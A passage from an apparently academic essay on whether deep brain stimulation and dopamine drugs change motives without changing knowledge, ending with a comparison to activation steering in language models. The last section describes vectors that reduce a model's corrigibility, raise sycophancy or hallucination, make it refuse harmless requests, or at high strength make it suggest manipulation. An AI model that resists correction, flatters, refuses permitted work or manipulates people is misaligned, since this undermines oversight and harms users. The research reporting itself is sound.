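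His reasons for choosing the current are less clear. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer, in *Authenticity or autonomy?* (2013), suggests that he may have felt more like himself when it was on. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, a 2026 paper, calls this speculative because it rests on Kraemer's interpretation and not on anything the patient said. A simpler explanation is that he couldn't bear to spend the rest of his life in bed and accepted the mania to avoid it. If so, he was acting on an ordinary value that he held without the current.

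His choice also meant that he could no longer competently change his mind while the current was on. To find out whether he still agreed, his doctors would have had to switch it off, which would have made him bedridden again.

### Mania that outlasts the current

Claeys, Santens and colleagues (2013) report a quicker recovery in *A manic episode after bilateral subthalamic stimulation*. A 68-year-old man stopped all his Parkinson's drugs after STN surgery, so the drugs are unlikely to have caused the mania that followed. About six weeks after the operation, he was sleeping an hour or two a day, buying lots of things and planning a swimming pool on top of his flat. He felt fantastic and did not realise he was ill. When doctors turned the stimulator off, the mania went away but his stiffness came back. They then restarted it more slowly, at 1.5 volts instead of 2, and he stayed well.

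Switching off the stimulation doesn't always end its effects. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a 64-year-old factory supervisor with a history of depression, who said that his depression lifted "the minute I opened my eyes" after surgery. For nine months he was talkative, sociable and slightly elated. He and his wife liked the change so much that they resisted any adjustment. Doctors then activated a second contact on the right electrode to treat the remaining symptoms on his left side. A week after he went home, his family reported that he was preoccupied with gambling and constantly irritable. The police later caught him driving dangerously. By then he believed that his doctors were conspiring with senior police officers, and he threatened to kill his wife.

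When doctors switched the stimulator off, his movement symptoms returned at once, but the mania continued. He spent six weeks in a psychiatric ward, taking lithium and an antipsychotic. Doctors then restarted the stimulator at his and his family's request and gradually returned it to its earlier level. His good mood came back without the mania. But he never accepted that he had been ill, or that the stimulation had contributed to his illness.

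This man was manic with the current off and well with it on a few weeks later, so the current wasn't simply switching his mania on and off. His state must also have depended on the lithium, on time, or on changes in his brain that built up over the preceding months. The case report suggests such changes in the circuits that restrain behaviour, which is plausible but hard to establish from one patient. His lasting lack of insight is an even bigger problem for the second premise. He was wrong about his recent past long after the mania ended, so the episode affected what he knew for longer than it affected what he wanted.

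### Asking for the patient's choice twice

Meier and D'Sa think doctors should use the stimulator's off switch when they ask patients to consent to other treatments. They distinguish two effects of the current. A threshold effect moves a patient above or below the legal standard for making a decision, as it did for the Dutch patient. A supra-threshold effect leaves the patient competent but changes which option they choose.

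Two fictional patients show how switching off brain stimulation can affect a person's competence or their choice. Without stimulation, Margaret's epileptic seizures make it hard for her to retain and weigh information, so doctors need to ask for her decision with the current on. Ruth, who has bowel cancer, is competent with the current on or off, but she accepts the riskier operation only when it is off.

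Under their proposal, if a patient seems incompetent, doctors would switch the stimulator on or off at least once and test again. If the patient is competent, doctors would offer to repeat the question with the stimulator in the other state, after waiting up to a few hours for the effects to wear off. If the two answers matched, doctors would accept that answer. Meier and D'Sa discuss five ways to handle answers that differ. The table shows how each would apply to Ruth, assuming that her stimulator is usually on and that doctors first asked her with it on.

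| How to decide | Result for Ruth | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the answer from her usual state | No riskier operation | Her settings may have to change later |
| Follow her latest answer | Riskier operation | The result depends on the order of the consultations |
| Follow her earliest answer | No riskier operation | She had the least time to think, and the law lets her change her mind |
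| Show her the reasons she gave in the other state, then ask again | Unknown | She can never judge from a neutral state |
| Change the options until she gives the same answer in both states | A plan she accepts either way | There may be no such plan |

Meier and D'Sa don't choose between these, because they think that would require a theory of the self. They expect the exchange of reasons to give the most detailed picture, but it would take a lot of doctors' time. A patient may also be unable to tell which of her reasons come from the current, since its effects blend into a story that seems coherent to her. Competent patients could refuse to have the stimulator changed and still make their own decision. Switching off a stimulator that treats a psychiatric illness could cause extreme distress, so the method suits those patients less well.

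Ruth, who is an invented patient, comes close to the case that the argument about caring and knowing needs, in which a preference changes but beliefs don't. Meier and D'Sa stipulate that she fully understands her options, yet they also make her pessimistic when the current is on. If she put her chance of a good recovery at 30% with the current on and 60% with it off, the stimulator would have changed a belief as well as a preference. Doctors could check for this in a real patient by asking for her estimate in both states. If her estimate stayed the same and her choice still changed, her case would be some of the best evidence yet for the argument.

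### Whether old values survive or get rebuilt

Suppose Victor, who approves of his gambling while on pramipexole, stops taking it and decides that his forty careful years were well spent after all. He may have kept his old values throughout, and the drug only reduced their influence. Or he may have rebuilt them from his memories, mood and circumstances once the drug was gone. Paul's case doesn't raise this question, because he disapproved of gambling all along and lost only an urge.

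When Mr. B.'s stimulator ran down, he went back to the Rolling Stones and his other old favourites. Losing the stimulation couldn't have supplied those particular tastes, so his brain must have kept some information about them. A fast, detailed return suggests that the old preferences survived, but his brain may have kept only his memories of the songs and of enjoying them, and quickly formed the same preferences again from those memories.

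The two explanations lead to different predictions when the figures have changed. The composite gambler described at the start visited a casino about four times a year before he took pramipexole. If his old values survived and regained their influence, he should want to go about four times a year again. If he rebuilds them, he will take his lost savings into account and may no longer want to go. Counting his visits wouldn't be enough to tell which had happened, because he might still like casinos but stay away out of fear. Researchers would have to ask him before, during and well after treatment what he thinks is worth doing.

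Whichever explanation is right, learned habits are a reason to doubt that stopping the drug works like a simple switch, because it would end the bias in learning without erasing what had already been learned. Consider the gambler whose biased learning left him expecting to win half his stake on every bet, when the average gain was really zero. Suppose that off the drug he learns equally fast from wins and losses, at a rate of 0.1. His expectation then shrinks by a tenth, on average, with each further bet, falling from 0.5 to about 0.17 after ten bets and 0.05 after 22. But if he stays away from the machines, he makes no bets that could correct the expectation, and it is still 0.5 when he next walks past a casino.

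George's longing disappeared much too quickly for a learned expectation to have been its only cause. That explanation better fits patients who recover over months, and it might better fit Drew's patients, who still responded to reward after missing a dose.

### Which state speaks for the person

The untreated state may not reveal the real person, because a patient who has just stopped an agonist may be in withdrawal, and one whose stimulator is off may be severely affected by illness. Leentjens and colleagues point out that people normally revise their values and their sense of who they are after events such as a divorce or a death, so they ask whether a patient finds the change disruptive or liberating. This test works reasonably well for someone with OCD who has lost his fear, but badly for mania, because the man who planned the rooftop swimming pool presumably found the change liberating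 too.

Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, judge whether a wish is authentic by how it relates to the person's values over time. Relatives can help because they often know what the patient has cared about for decades. But a companion article with the same main title, *Deep brain stimulation, authenticity and value* (2017), warns that patients can feel alienated if others try to impose values on them. Also, if only long-held values were authentic, Victor could never authentically decide that he had been too careful.

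A person's choice in one state should probably count for more if, in that state, they understand the facts, know what life is like in both states and can explain their choice. The Dutch patient met these conditions only while unstimulated, so his doctors were right to ask him then. Ruth might meet them in both states, in which case her surgeons would still have to choose between two competent answers when planning the operation.

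## Gain control or a separate goal module

Ruth, the hypothetical cancer patient, changes her mind about an operation when doctors switch off her stimulator. George's urge to gamble went away two days after he stopped taking his drug. If a treatment can change what someone wants without changing what they know, the brain may store goals in a separate module, which would make the third premise false. But the treatments could instead be changing how much weight the brain gives to existing signals, which wouldn't require a separate module.

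### Two kinds of module and a measure of separability

A functional module is a component that does one job and can change how it does that job without affecting the rest of the system. An anatomical module is a piece of tissue, or a type of cell, that does one job. The two need not coincide. A surgeon can find the subthalamic nucleus on a scan, but it isn't a functional module because loops for movement, planning and motivation all run through it. Cells scattered across the cortex that only tracked thirst would be a functional module, even though a surgeon couldn't remove them.

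A functional module for goals would be a bigger problem for the argument. If a component held a person's goals and nothing else, we would expect that caring could change without knowledge changing, and we could learn nothing about integrated systems from these cases.

Most real systems fall somewhere between fully modular and fully integrated, so it helps to treat separability as a matter of degree:

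separability = change in motives / change in knowledge

Suppose Luc, an invented patient who used to gamble now and then, starts taking pramipexole. Before and after he starts, researchers measure how much he would pay for an evening at the slot machines and how accurately he estimates the odds and his losses. They express both changes in standard deviations. If the price rises by 2 and his accuracy falls by 0.1, the separability, which is the ratio of the two changes, is 20. If his accuracy falls by 1, it is 2. If they find no change in accuracy, they can give only a lower bound, because every test misses small changes. For example, if the test can't detect a fall of less than 0.2, the separability is at least 10.

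The number depends on the treatment, the person and the tests, so it is mainly useful for comparing treatments measured in the same way. A high number also doesn't prove there is a goal module, because a change in gain could produce the same result.

### What gain does

Gain is a factor that multiplies the effect of a signal without changing what the signal represents. Servan-Schreiber, Printz and Cohen (1990), in *A Network Model of Catecholamine Effects*, used it to explain how dopamine and noradrenaline affect attention. Both chemicals seem to make cells respond more strongly to whatever input they get, whether it excites or inhibits them. In the model, a cell's chance of firing is:

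f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(gx + B))

Here x is the cell's total input, g is the gain, and B is a fixed bias that sets how active the cell is at rest. With B at −1 and a gain of 1, an input of +2 gives a 73% chance of firing and an input of −2 gives 5%. Doubling the gain changes these chances to 95% and 0.7%. The cell separates the two inputs more sharply, but what each input represents stays the same.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues proved that raising the gain doesn't help a single cell tell a signal from noise, since it amplifies both. It does help a chain of cells, because some of the noise enters after the first cell has amplified the signal. They trained a simulated network to notice when the same letter appeared twice in a row. Raising the gain from 1.0 to 1.1 cut the share of repeats it missed from 13.0% to 6.6%, with almost no change in false alarms. In people, the stimulant methylphenidate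 cut misses from 11.7% to 5.5%. The close match isn't very impressive, because the team could choose how far to raise the gain. The more important result is that the network's behaviour changed a lot while its connections, which held everything it had learned, stayed the same.

The network got better at a task without acquiring a new goal, so we can infer little about caring from this result alone. Gain can also act on beliefs, like the weight on prior beliefs in REBUS, and it may interfere with what a person knows. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that at high gain a strong signal could wipe out a weak one early in processing. If the casino lights are the strong signal and the thought of the savings is the weak one, the result would look like Karim's failure to think of the cost.

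### Reversing a preference without new learning

Collins and Frank (2014), in *Opponent Actor Learning (OpAL)*, apply the same idea to choice. Their model gives each action two numbers. G is its learned benefit, held in the connections to the striatal cells that release actions, and N is its learned cost, held in the connections to the cells that suppress them. The pull towards an action is:

Act = β_G·G − β_N·N

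The weights β_G and β_N determine how strongly the two groups of cells express what they have learned. Dopamine excites the first group and quiets the second, so more dopamine at the moment of choice raises β_G and lowers β_N. The chance of choosing an action is e^Act for that action divided by the sum of e^Act for all the options.

Suppose the slot machines have G = 3 and N = 4 for Luc, and staying at home always scores 0. With both weights at 1, Act is 3 − 4 = −1, and the chance that he gambles is e^−1 / (e^−1 + 1), or 27%. If a drug changes the weights to 1.5 for G and 0.5 for N, Act is 4.5 − 2 = +2.5 and the chance is 92%. He now prefers to gamble, although G and N are still 3 and 4.

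The result depends somewhat on the assumption about staying at home. If staying at home had a benefit of 1 and a cost of 1, the drug would make it more attractive too, and the chance of gambling would rise only to 82%.

Jaskir and Frank (2023), in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency*, write the two weights as β(1 + ρ) and β(1 − ρ), where ρ stands for the dopamine state and β for how consistently the person picks the better option. With β at 1, Luc's choices change like this:

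| ρ | β_G | β_N | Act | Chance of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −4.5 | 1% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 43% |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | +0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +2.5 | 92% |

His preference reverses when ρ passes one seventh, or about 0.14. Someone with G = 1 and N = 4 would still prefer to stay at home when ρ is 0.5, because their threshold is 0.6. This could help explain why surveys find only an inconsistent link between agonist dose and impulse control disorders, even though lowering the dose helps many patients. A small dose might be enough to reverse the preference of someone near their threshold, while a large dose might have no visible effect on someone far from it.

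### Why equal scaling is not enough

If a drug multiplied both weights by the same factor k, Luc's score would be k × (3 − 4), or −k. He would gamble 12% of the time at k = 2 and 38% of the time at k = 0.5. As k approaches zero, his choices become random and the figure approaches 50%. Raising both weights therefore makes him follow his existing preference more consistently, while lowering them makes him more erratic, but neither change can make him prefer the casino.

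The exception is an action held back by something the gain doesn't affect. In Servan-Schreiber's formula, the gain multiplies the input but not the bias. With a bias of −1, an input of 0.8 gives a 45% chance of firing at a gain of 1 and 55% at a gain of 1.5. If an action goes ahead whenever this chance exceeds 50%, raising the gain is enough to trigger it. But this works only if the input, the action's net pull, is already positive. Luc's net pull towards the casino is negative, so more gain makes him less likely to go.

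A true reversal therefore needs separate channels for benefit and cost, so that a drug can change one more than the other, or it needs new learning. In the opponent model, each outcome changes both numbers in proportion to their current size:

G ← G + αGδ

N ← N − αNδ

Suppose the learning rate α is 0.1 and Luc wins twice in a row, each time with a prediction error δ of +1. G rises from 3 to 3.3 and then 3.63, while N falls from 4 to 3.6 and then 3.24. Even with equal weights, Act is now +0.39 and he gambles 60% of the time. Two losses would have had the opposite effect, so how often he gambles depends on luck and on any tendency to learn more from wins than from losses.

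Reweighting can also lead to learning. Luc has to sit down at a machine before he can win, and a drug that raises β_G makes him do so more often. Collins and Frank describe an experiment in which rodents practised a motor skill on a drug that blocks dopamine. They performed badly, and even after the drug had left their bodies they learned more slowly than animals that had never seen the task. Animals that got the drug without the practice did not show this slowing. The drug's immediate effect on performance had evidently become a lasting one. In a gambler, a change of gain could similarly lead to a habit that remains after he stops taking pramipexole. This would fit both George's quick recovery and the slow recovery of some other patients.

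A third possibility is that a treatment adds a fixed amount to the pull of an action. Adding 3.5 to Luc's score would also take it from −1 to +2.5. An experiment by Tai and colleagues, which Collins and Frank simulate, seems to fit this pattern. When the researchers stimulated action-releasing cells on one side of a mouse's brain as it chose, the mouse behaved as if the action on the opposite side had recently become more valuable.

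Researchers could tell reweighting from a fixed push by comparing several activities. With ρ at 0.5, reweighting raises a score by half of G + N, which is 3.5 for the slot machines but only 1 for a game of patience where G and N are both 1. A fixed push would raise both scores by the same amount. Reweighting therefore raises scores most for activities with a lot to gain and a lot to lose. Gambling away one's savings and having an affair both fit that description, but binge eating fits it less obviously.

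### Whether the brain has two channels

The evidence for separate benefit and cost channels, reviewed in *Adaptive Cost-Benefit Control Fueled by Striatal Dopamine* (Frank, 2025), is fairly good in rodents and more indirect in people. In one experiment, the action-suppressing cells became active when a rat took a risk and got nothing. When the researchers switched these cells on during a choice, rats that normally took risks picked the safe option. The cells weren't just stopping movement, because the rats still had to move to make the safe choice. In other work, drugs acting on these cells changed how strongly effort deterred animals without changing their sensitivity to the reward.

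In the most useful human studies, researchers change the drug only after learning has finished. Collins and Frank describe two. In one, Parkinson's patients learned about a set of options before either taking their medication or going without it. Those on medication did better at choosing good options than at avoiding bad ones. In the other, researchers assigned rewards to the outcomes only after patients had learned which choice led to which outcome. Patients on medication were again better at getting the most rewarding outcomes. Biased learning can't explain either result. The effects were smaller than in studies where the drug could also affect learning, so reweighting is probably only part of what these drugs do.

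The simplest version of the two-channel theory is wrong, however. If one group of cells only promoted movement and the other only suppressed it, they should take turns, but both are active when an animal moves. Frank replies that the suppressing cells may be holding back rival actions, and the network models he favours show both groups active together. He also acknowledges that the suppressing cells' role in avoiding demanding actions is more controversial than dopamine's role in seeking rewards. *A Dual Role Hypothesis of the Cortico-Basal-Ganglia Pathways* presents the opponent model alongside a rival account of what the two pathways do, though it credits the opponent model with explaining why animals that lose dopamine switch from demanding, rewarding options to easier, less rewarding ones.

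Zhuang and colleagues' recordings in mice closely resemble a rise in β_G and a fall in β_N. In parkinsonian mice on pramipexole, 58% of the action-releasing cells fired more and 73% of the suppressing cells fired less. In healthy mice, most cells of both kinds were back to normal by the time of day when the team tested behaviour. The change also grew with repeated doses. By the fourth, the drug excited more cells, and excited them more strongly, than it had on the first, and the mice had become more impulsive. A gain that rises over repeated doses might partly explain why some patients start gambling only after years on the same drug, although four doses in a mouse are very different from years of treatment in a patient.

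These mice's choices fit the opponent model less well. Giving benefits more weight should have made them choose the larger portion of food more often, but they chose it less often, even when it came without delay. So the equation's fit to the cells' firing is stronger evidence for a difference in how the two groups of cells respond to the drug than for the idea that their activity represents benefit and cost.

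### What G and N leave out

G and N are connection strengths in the striatum, which nobody can read off and state. They aren't what Luc knows, so the worked example doesn't by itself show a change in caring with knowledge held fixed. *Learning the payoffs and costs of actions* points out that in the original opponent model, G and N don't even settle at an action's true payoff and cost. If an action repeatedly brings a cost and then a payoff, both shrink to zero. The paper proposes a different learning rule that, under certain conditions, reaches the true values. Jaskir and Frank keep the original rule but slow learning as the model becomes more certain, which stops G and N from decaying.

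Another component of the model, the critic, estimates what an action is worth on average, which is closer to knowledge. It generates the prediction errors that train G and N, but it doesn't make the choice. So the model already allows a gap between what someone expects and what they pursue.

Healthy people seem to show a gap between preference and knowledge even without a drug. In an experiment that Frank describes, people learned to choose between two options that won 75% and 25% of the time, and separately between two that lost 75% and 25% of the time. When they later chose across the pairs, they tended to prefer the option that lost 25% of the time to the one that won 25% of the time, though only the second could gain them anything. The opponent model reproduces this because the preferred option had been the better of its pair and had often turned out better than expected. But people may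 also have misjudged how often each option won or lost, so one would have to ask them to be sure that preference had separated from knowledge.

### The best case for gain

A change in gain should affect many pursuits at once and depend on the dose, and the person's history should determine which pursuit dominates. The clinical cases fit this quite well, since more than half of Dodd's gamblers also developed other strong urges. Brain stimulation can also evoke urgency or resolve without supplying a goal.

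The model shows how changing one setting could favor a particular pursuit. Suppose Luc has three ways to spend an evening, with the benefits and costs below. The last three columns give his score for each when dopamine is low (benefits weighted by 0.5 and costs by 1.5), medium (both by 1) and high (benefits by 1.5 and costs by 0.5).

| Evening | G | N | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
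| Casino | 3 | 4 | −4.5 | −1.0 | **2.5** |
| Dinner with his sister | 2 | 1.5 | −1.25 | **0.5** | 2.25 |
| Sofa | 0.5 | 0.2 | **−0.05** | 0.3 | 0.65 |

He is most likely to stay on the sofa when dopamine is low, see his sister when it is medium and go to the casino when it is high. The dopamine setting contains no information about casinos, so a man with different memories might have gone to a shopping centre or a brothel at the same setting. In a similar example from Collins and Frank, the same learned numbers lead to three different choices at three levels of dopamine.

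Some patients are compulsive and apathetic at once, as many of Drew's were, and this account has difficulty explaining them. In the table, a high setting raises every score, so Luc should be more willing to do anything. He can still choose the casino over dinner with his sister when he can't do both, but the model doesn't predict that he will sit at home on evenings when the casino is closed. Patients who do that may have different levels of dopamine activity in different parts of the striatum, which is plausible in Parkinson's disease but more complicated than an increase in a single gain.

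### The best case for a module

Supporters of a goal module can point out that the treatments have selective effects. The drugs that cause most impulse control disorders act on D2-like receptors, perhaps mainly D3, and tavapadon, which does not act on them, has caused very few cases so far. Moving an electrode by 5 mm can make a feeling of determination disappear. In Zhuang's mice, the loss of sensitivity to reward size was related to how much dopamine the toxin had destroyed in the dorsomedial striatum, but not in the two other parts of the striatum the team measured.

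All this shows that place and receptor matter, but gain control would also have to act somewhere. Effects on some rewards but not others are harder to explain as a change in gain, and a study of the vagus nerve provides an example. This nerve carries signals between the gut and the brain, and one of its branches reaches the ear. In *Vagus nerve stimulation boosts the drive to work for rewards*, Neuser, Teckentrup and colleagues (2020) stimulated it through the skin of the ear in 81 volunteers, who also had a session of sham stimulation. The volunteers pressed a button as fast as they could to win food or money.

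With real stimulation, the volunteers built up speed about 5% faster, roughly half the effect of making the reward ten times bigger. Stimulating the left ear sped them up more for food than for money, but the effect of stimulating the right ear didn't differ between the two. Differences in their past experience with food and money probably don't explain this, because they worked about equally hard for both.

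A module for food-seeking would produce this kind of result. But the evidence that the effect differs between the two ears is weak (P = 0.037, with no correction for the number of comparisons), and the specificity could come from the nerve rather than from a store of goals. A signal that normally carries information about the stomach might well affect the pursuit of food more than the pursuit of money.

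The same study raises a problem for a simple gain account. The stimulation changed how the volunteers acted but not how much they said they wanted each reward. If it had multiplied the effect of wanting, they should have sped up most for the rewards they wanted most. Instead, Neuser and colleagues found that stimulation made speed depend less on wanting, because people worked harder for rewards they didn't much want. That looks more like a fixed boost to effort than like gain.

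On balance, gain control fits the evidence from patients better than a separate goal module does, provided that "gain" includes separate weights for benefit and cost and that these weights can differ between brain regions. The brain probably does have partly separate machinery for weighing benefits and costs, and one could fairly call that a functional module. But this module weighs whatever the person has learned about and doesn't hold a list of goals.

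### Dopamine and neutral facts

In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) found that dopamine helps rats learn facts that have no value to them. If dopamine does more than affect how strongly people pursue things, dopamine drugs may change what people know as well as what they want.

The rats first learned that a visual signal came before a particular sound, X. The team then played a new sound, C, together with the visual signal. Rats normally learn very little about C in this situation, because the visual signal already predicts X. But as X began, the team made the rats' midbrain dopamine cells fire for one second. Nothing good or bad had happened yet. The rats learned only later that sugar pellets followed X.

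When the rats later heard C alone, they went to look for food, so they must have learned that C leads to X. But they wouldn't press a lever to hear C, though they would press one to hear X. The burst of dopamine had led them to connect the two sounds without making C attractive. A second experiment used more bursts of dopamine, and the sound still gained no value of its own.

The first experiment had only eight stimulated rats and eight controls, and a study that small can easily produce a negative result, such as the failure to press for C, by chance. Frank also stresses that most dopamine signals in the striatum do track whether things are going better or worse than expected. Signals of pure surprise occur mainly in other regions, such as the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex.

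Still, Sharpe and colleagues found that rats would press a lever to stimulate these same dopamine cells. The cells can therefore drive an animal to act and also help it learn what follows what. This is some of the most direct support for the third premise, because motives and knowledge share parts even in what people most often call the reward system. This overlap also makes it harder to change only one of them. A drug that distorts dopamine signals for years could change what a patient learns about the world as well as what he pursues, although pramipexole's constant action is very different from a one-second burst.

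### From a push to a structure

Luc's case removes much of the apparent conflict between the third premise and a change in what someone cares about that leaves almost everything else intact. His preference reverses completely in a model that has no store of goals, only learned numbers for every action and two weights that apply to all of them.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "integrated" means. The third premise defines it to mean that knowledge and motives share parts and that goals have no separate store. A reversal like Luc's is possible in a system that is integrated in this sense. The definition is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion more modest. Neither the brain nor the opponent model is integrated in the stronger sense that every part affects every other part equally. Both have channels that a drug can affect unequally, which is why caring can change apart from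 knowing.

An electrode or a drug may change what someone pursues by altering one quantity that many decisions depend on. So if current at some spot changes what a person wants, it doesn't follow that the person's wants are located there. A petrol tax has a similar effect on driving. A government can change where people drive by raising the tax from a single office, but nobody's destination is stored in the tax. The effect depends on where people already wanted to go and how far away those places are.

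An intervention that changed one goal and left the others alone, in people with very different histories, would be better evidence for a separate store of goals. A site where different patterns of current reliably produced different goals would be stronger evidence still. Neither drugs nor brain stimulation has produced a result like either of these.

Being able to manipulate a system also doesn't mean being able to give it a chosen goal. If Luc has never heard opera, no setting of ρ would make him love it, because the model would contain no learned benefit to amplify. Adding a goal would require changing G and N for that pursuit alone.

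Kravitz and colleagues did a very simple version of this in mice, in an experiment that Collins and Frank also simulate. After a mouse made a particular choice, they stimulated its action-releasing cells. The mouse came to prefer that choice and still did in the first few trials of later sessions, so it must have learned the preference. Stimulating the action-suppressing cells taught mice to avoid the choice, though the avoidance wore off sooner. The researchers controlled which preference the mouse acquired through the timing of the stimulation, not its location. They could reinforce a choice only after the mouse had made it, so the method can strengthen something an animal has already tried but can't give it a goal it has never encountered.

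## Activation steering in language models compared with brain stimulation

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Researchers can give one something like a new goal of their choosing, which nobody has done to a person with brain stimulation. In activation steering, they add a chosen vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. They can ask the model the same questions with and without the vector, much as doctors can question a patient with a stimulator on and off. If a vector changed what a model chose without changing which facts it got right, the result would resemble the clinical cases, and a model is much easier to inspect than a brain.

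### Adding a vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. In GPT-2-XL, a small early model, the list has 1,600 numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in information from earlier tokens, calculates an update and adds it to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

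Because the layers build up a total, a researcher can add something to it too. The usual method is:

v = mean activation on examples that show a trait − mean activation on examples that don't

h ← h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer and α is the steering strength. A negative α steers the model away from the trait. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the average was (3, 1) on flattering replies and (1, 1) on frank ones. Then v would be (2, 0), and with α at 1.5, an activation of (0, 4) would become (3, 4).

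The method comes from two papers. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed each vector from a single pair of prompts. When they added "Love" minus "Hate", a model that normally continued "I hate you because" with an insult instead wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over many pairs to reduce noise. One of their vectors was for corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people change it. In the larger of two Llama 2 chat models, the probability of a corrigible answer rose from 0.57 to 0.83 when they added the vector and fell to 0.45 when they subtracted it.

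In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues automated this for personality traits. Their method needs only a short description of a trait, such as flattery, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Another language model then writes instructions that bring out or suppress the trait, and the difference between the resulting activations is the "persona vector".

### What steering does to general knowledge

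Researchers usually check a steered model's knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. Panickssery and colleagues cut each question to two options and recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct one. The average was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it, which they describe as no significant effect. But random guessing would average 0.5, so the fall to 0.57 removed almost half of the model's advantage over guessing. Subtracting a vector usually lowered the average more than adding one.

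More recent results look better but are less relevant. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested persona vectors for flattery and hallucination (making up facts) on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. As they varied the strength, MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 percentage points. However, they added the vector during extra training and removed it before the test, so this result doesn't show how steering a model while it answers affects its scores. *PERSONA* (2026) describes a system that sets the strength for each prompt and doesn't lower MMLU scores. But it set strengths near zero on the MMLU questions, so it hardly steered the model during the test.

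### Why some vectors work better than others

Steering works much better for some behaviours than for others. In Panickssery's larger model, adding the vector for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) lowered the probability of a sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60, and subtracting the vector lowered the probability to 0.56. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 sets of questions and found that the effect also varied from one input to the next. Steering was more reliable when the pairs of examples all differed in roughly the same direction. Braun concludes that a single straight direction is too simple to capture some behaviours.

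The choice of examples matters too. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared ways to get a vector for behaviours such as writing with lots of emojis. In one, they gave the model an instruction and a question, then recorded its activation just before it answered. In another, they showed it a finished answer full of emojis and averaged the activations over the text. The first method succeeded 47.6% of the time across three models and the second only 19.8%, even though only the second used text that contained the behaviour. These are the best scores over many layers and steering strengths, so a vector would probably do worse in ordinary use.

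Ye and colleagues infer that a good vector mostly captures what the model is about to do. That can include stating a fact as well as pursuing something. They found the same pattern when the task was to give the opposite of a word, where the model has to use a fact about language. Their inference therefore doesn't establish that a vector is closer to being moved to act than to holding a belief.

### Prior odds and evidence

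Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that steering changes a model's prior, as REBUS proposes that psychedelics do to people. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether various statements were things it would say, and measured how often it answered as, for example, a psychopath would. They could make such answers more likely by steering, or by putting examples of them in the prompt. In their account, steering changes the odds the model starts from, while each example adds evidence:

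log odds = b + aα + γNᵖ

Here b is the starting point, α is the steering strength, a is how much the steering matters and N is the number of examples. γ is the weight of the examples, and p is below 1 because each further example adds less than the one before. Log odds of 0 mean a 50% chance. With invented values of b = −4, a = 2, γ = 1 and p = 0.5, the chance of a psychopathic answer is:

| Examples in the prompt | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 |
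|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Steering at a strength of 1 reduces the number of examples needed to reach 50% from 16 to 4. The same steering adds 10 percentage points with no examples and 38 points with 16 examples, so a modest amount can have a large effect on a model that is already close to switching.

The equation closely predicted the model's average answers at steering strengths that weren't used to fit it (r = 0.98). It fails at high strengths, and steering had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini.

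### Whether steering changes caring or belief

Bigelow and colleagues say that steering changes the model's "belief", but they measured how the model answered questions about what it would say. If this is a belief, it is about what sort of speaker the model is supposed to be, which doesn't count as knowledge in the sense this argument uses.

Their equation would also fit a change in caring. In the opponent model of dopamine, the log odds that Luc gambles are equal to his score for the casino, so a treatment that adds a fixed amount to the score shifts the odds just as steering does. We therefore can't tell from the good fit whether a vector makes a model more confident about something or more inclined towards it. The fit does suggest that steering adds a fixed amount to the log odds rather than changing the gain, since the amount is the same however many examples are in the prompt.

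To tell whether steering changed what a model cares about or what it believes, we would have to test whether it still knows the facts that matter to the choice. One of Panickssery's vectors was for "myopic reward", a preference for a small reward now over a larger one later. Adding it raised the probability of the impatient answer from 0.49 to 0.66, while the MMLU score went from 0.63 to 0.65. This is the closest of these results to the clinical pattern, but MMLU doesn't test knowledge of the rewards on offer. If a steered model picks a small cake today over a larger one next week, researchers should also ask it which cake is larger. If it answers correctly and still picks the small one, steering has changed its choice without changing the relevant knowledge.

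Other vectors may change something closer to belief. Steering a model towards refusal can make it refuse a harmless request and cite ethical concerns. Either it now treats the request as harmful, or it has become less willing to help and gives the usual excuse. A hallucination vector is an even worse example of a change in what a model cares about, because it is meant to change whether the model states true things.

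### Reversibility and dose

Steering is easier to undo than DBS. It doesn't alter the weights, which hold what the model learned in training, so a new conversation without the vector starts as if the model had never been steered. DBS electrodes leave scars, and one patient's mania continued after doctors switched off his stimulator.

Within a conversation, though, steering can affect later replies even after it stops, because the model rereads its earlier replies each time it writes. If 16 steered replies counted as examples in Bigelow's equation, the chance of another psychopathic answer in the table would still be 50% after researchers removed the vector, compared with 2% at the start. This would resemble a gambling habit that continues after a patient stops taking the drug. The 50% figure is only a guess, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted the equation to ready-made examples, not steered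 replies.

Researchers can vary the strength of a vector much as doctors can vary the current. The textbook describes a vector for "evil" that makes a model's advice slightly less ethical at a strength of 0.5. At 1.5 the model suggests manipulation, and at 2.5 it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. In related work on ten personality vectors, nine increased the measured trait almost linearly with strength.

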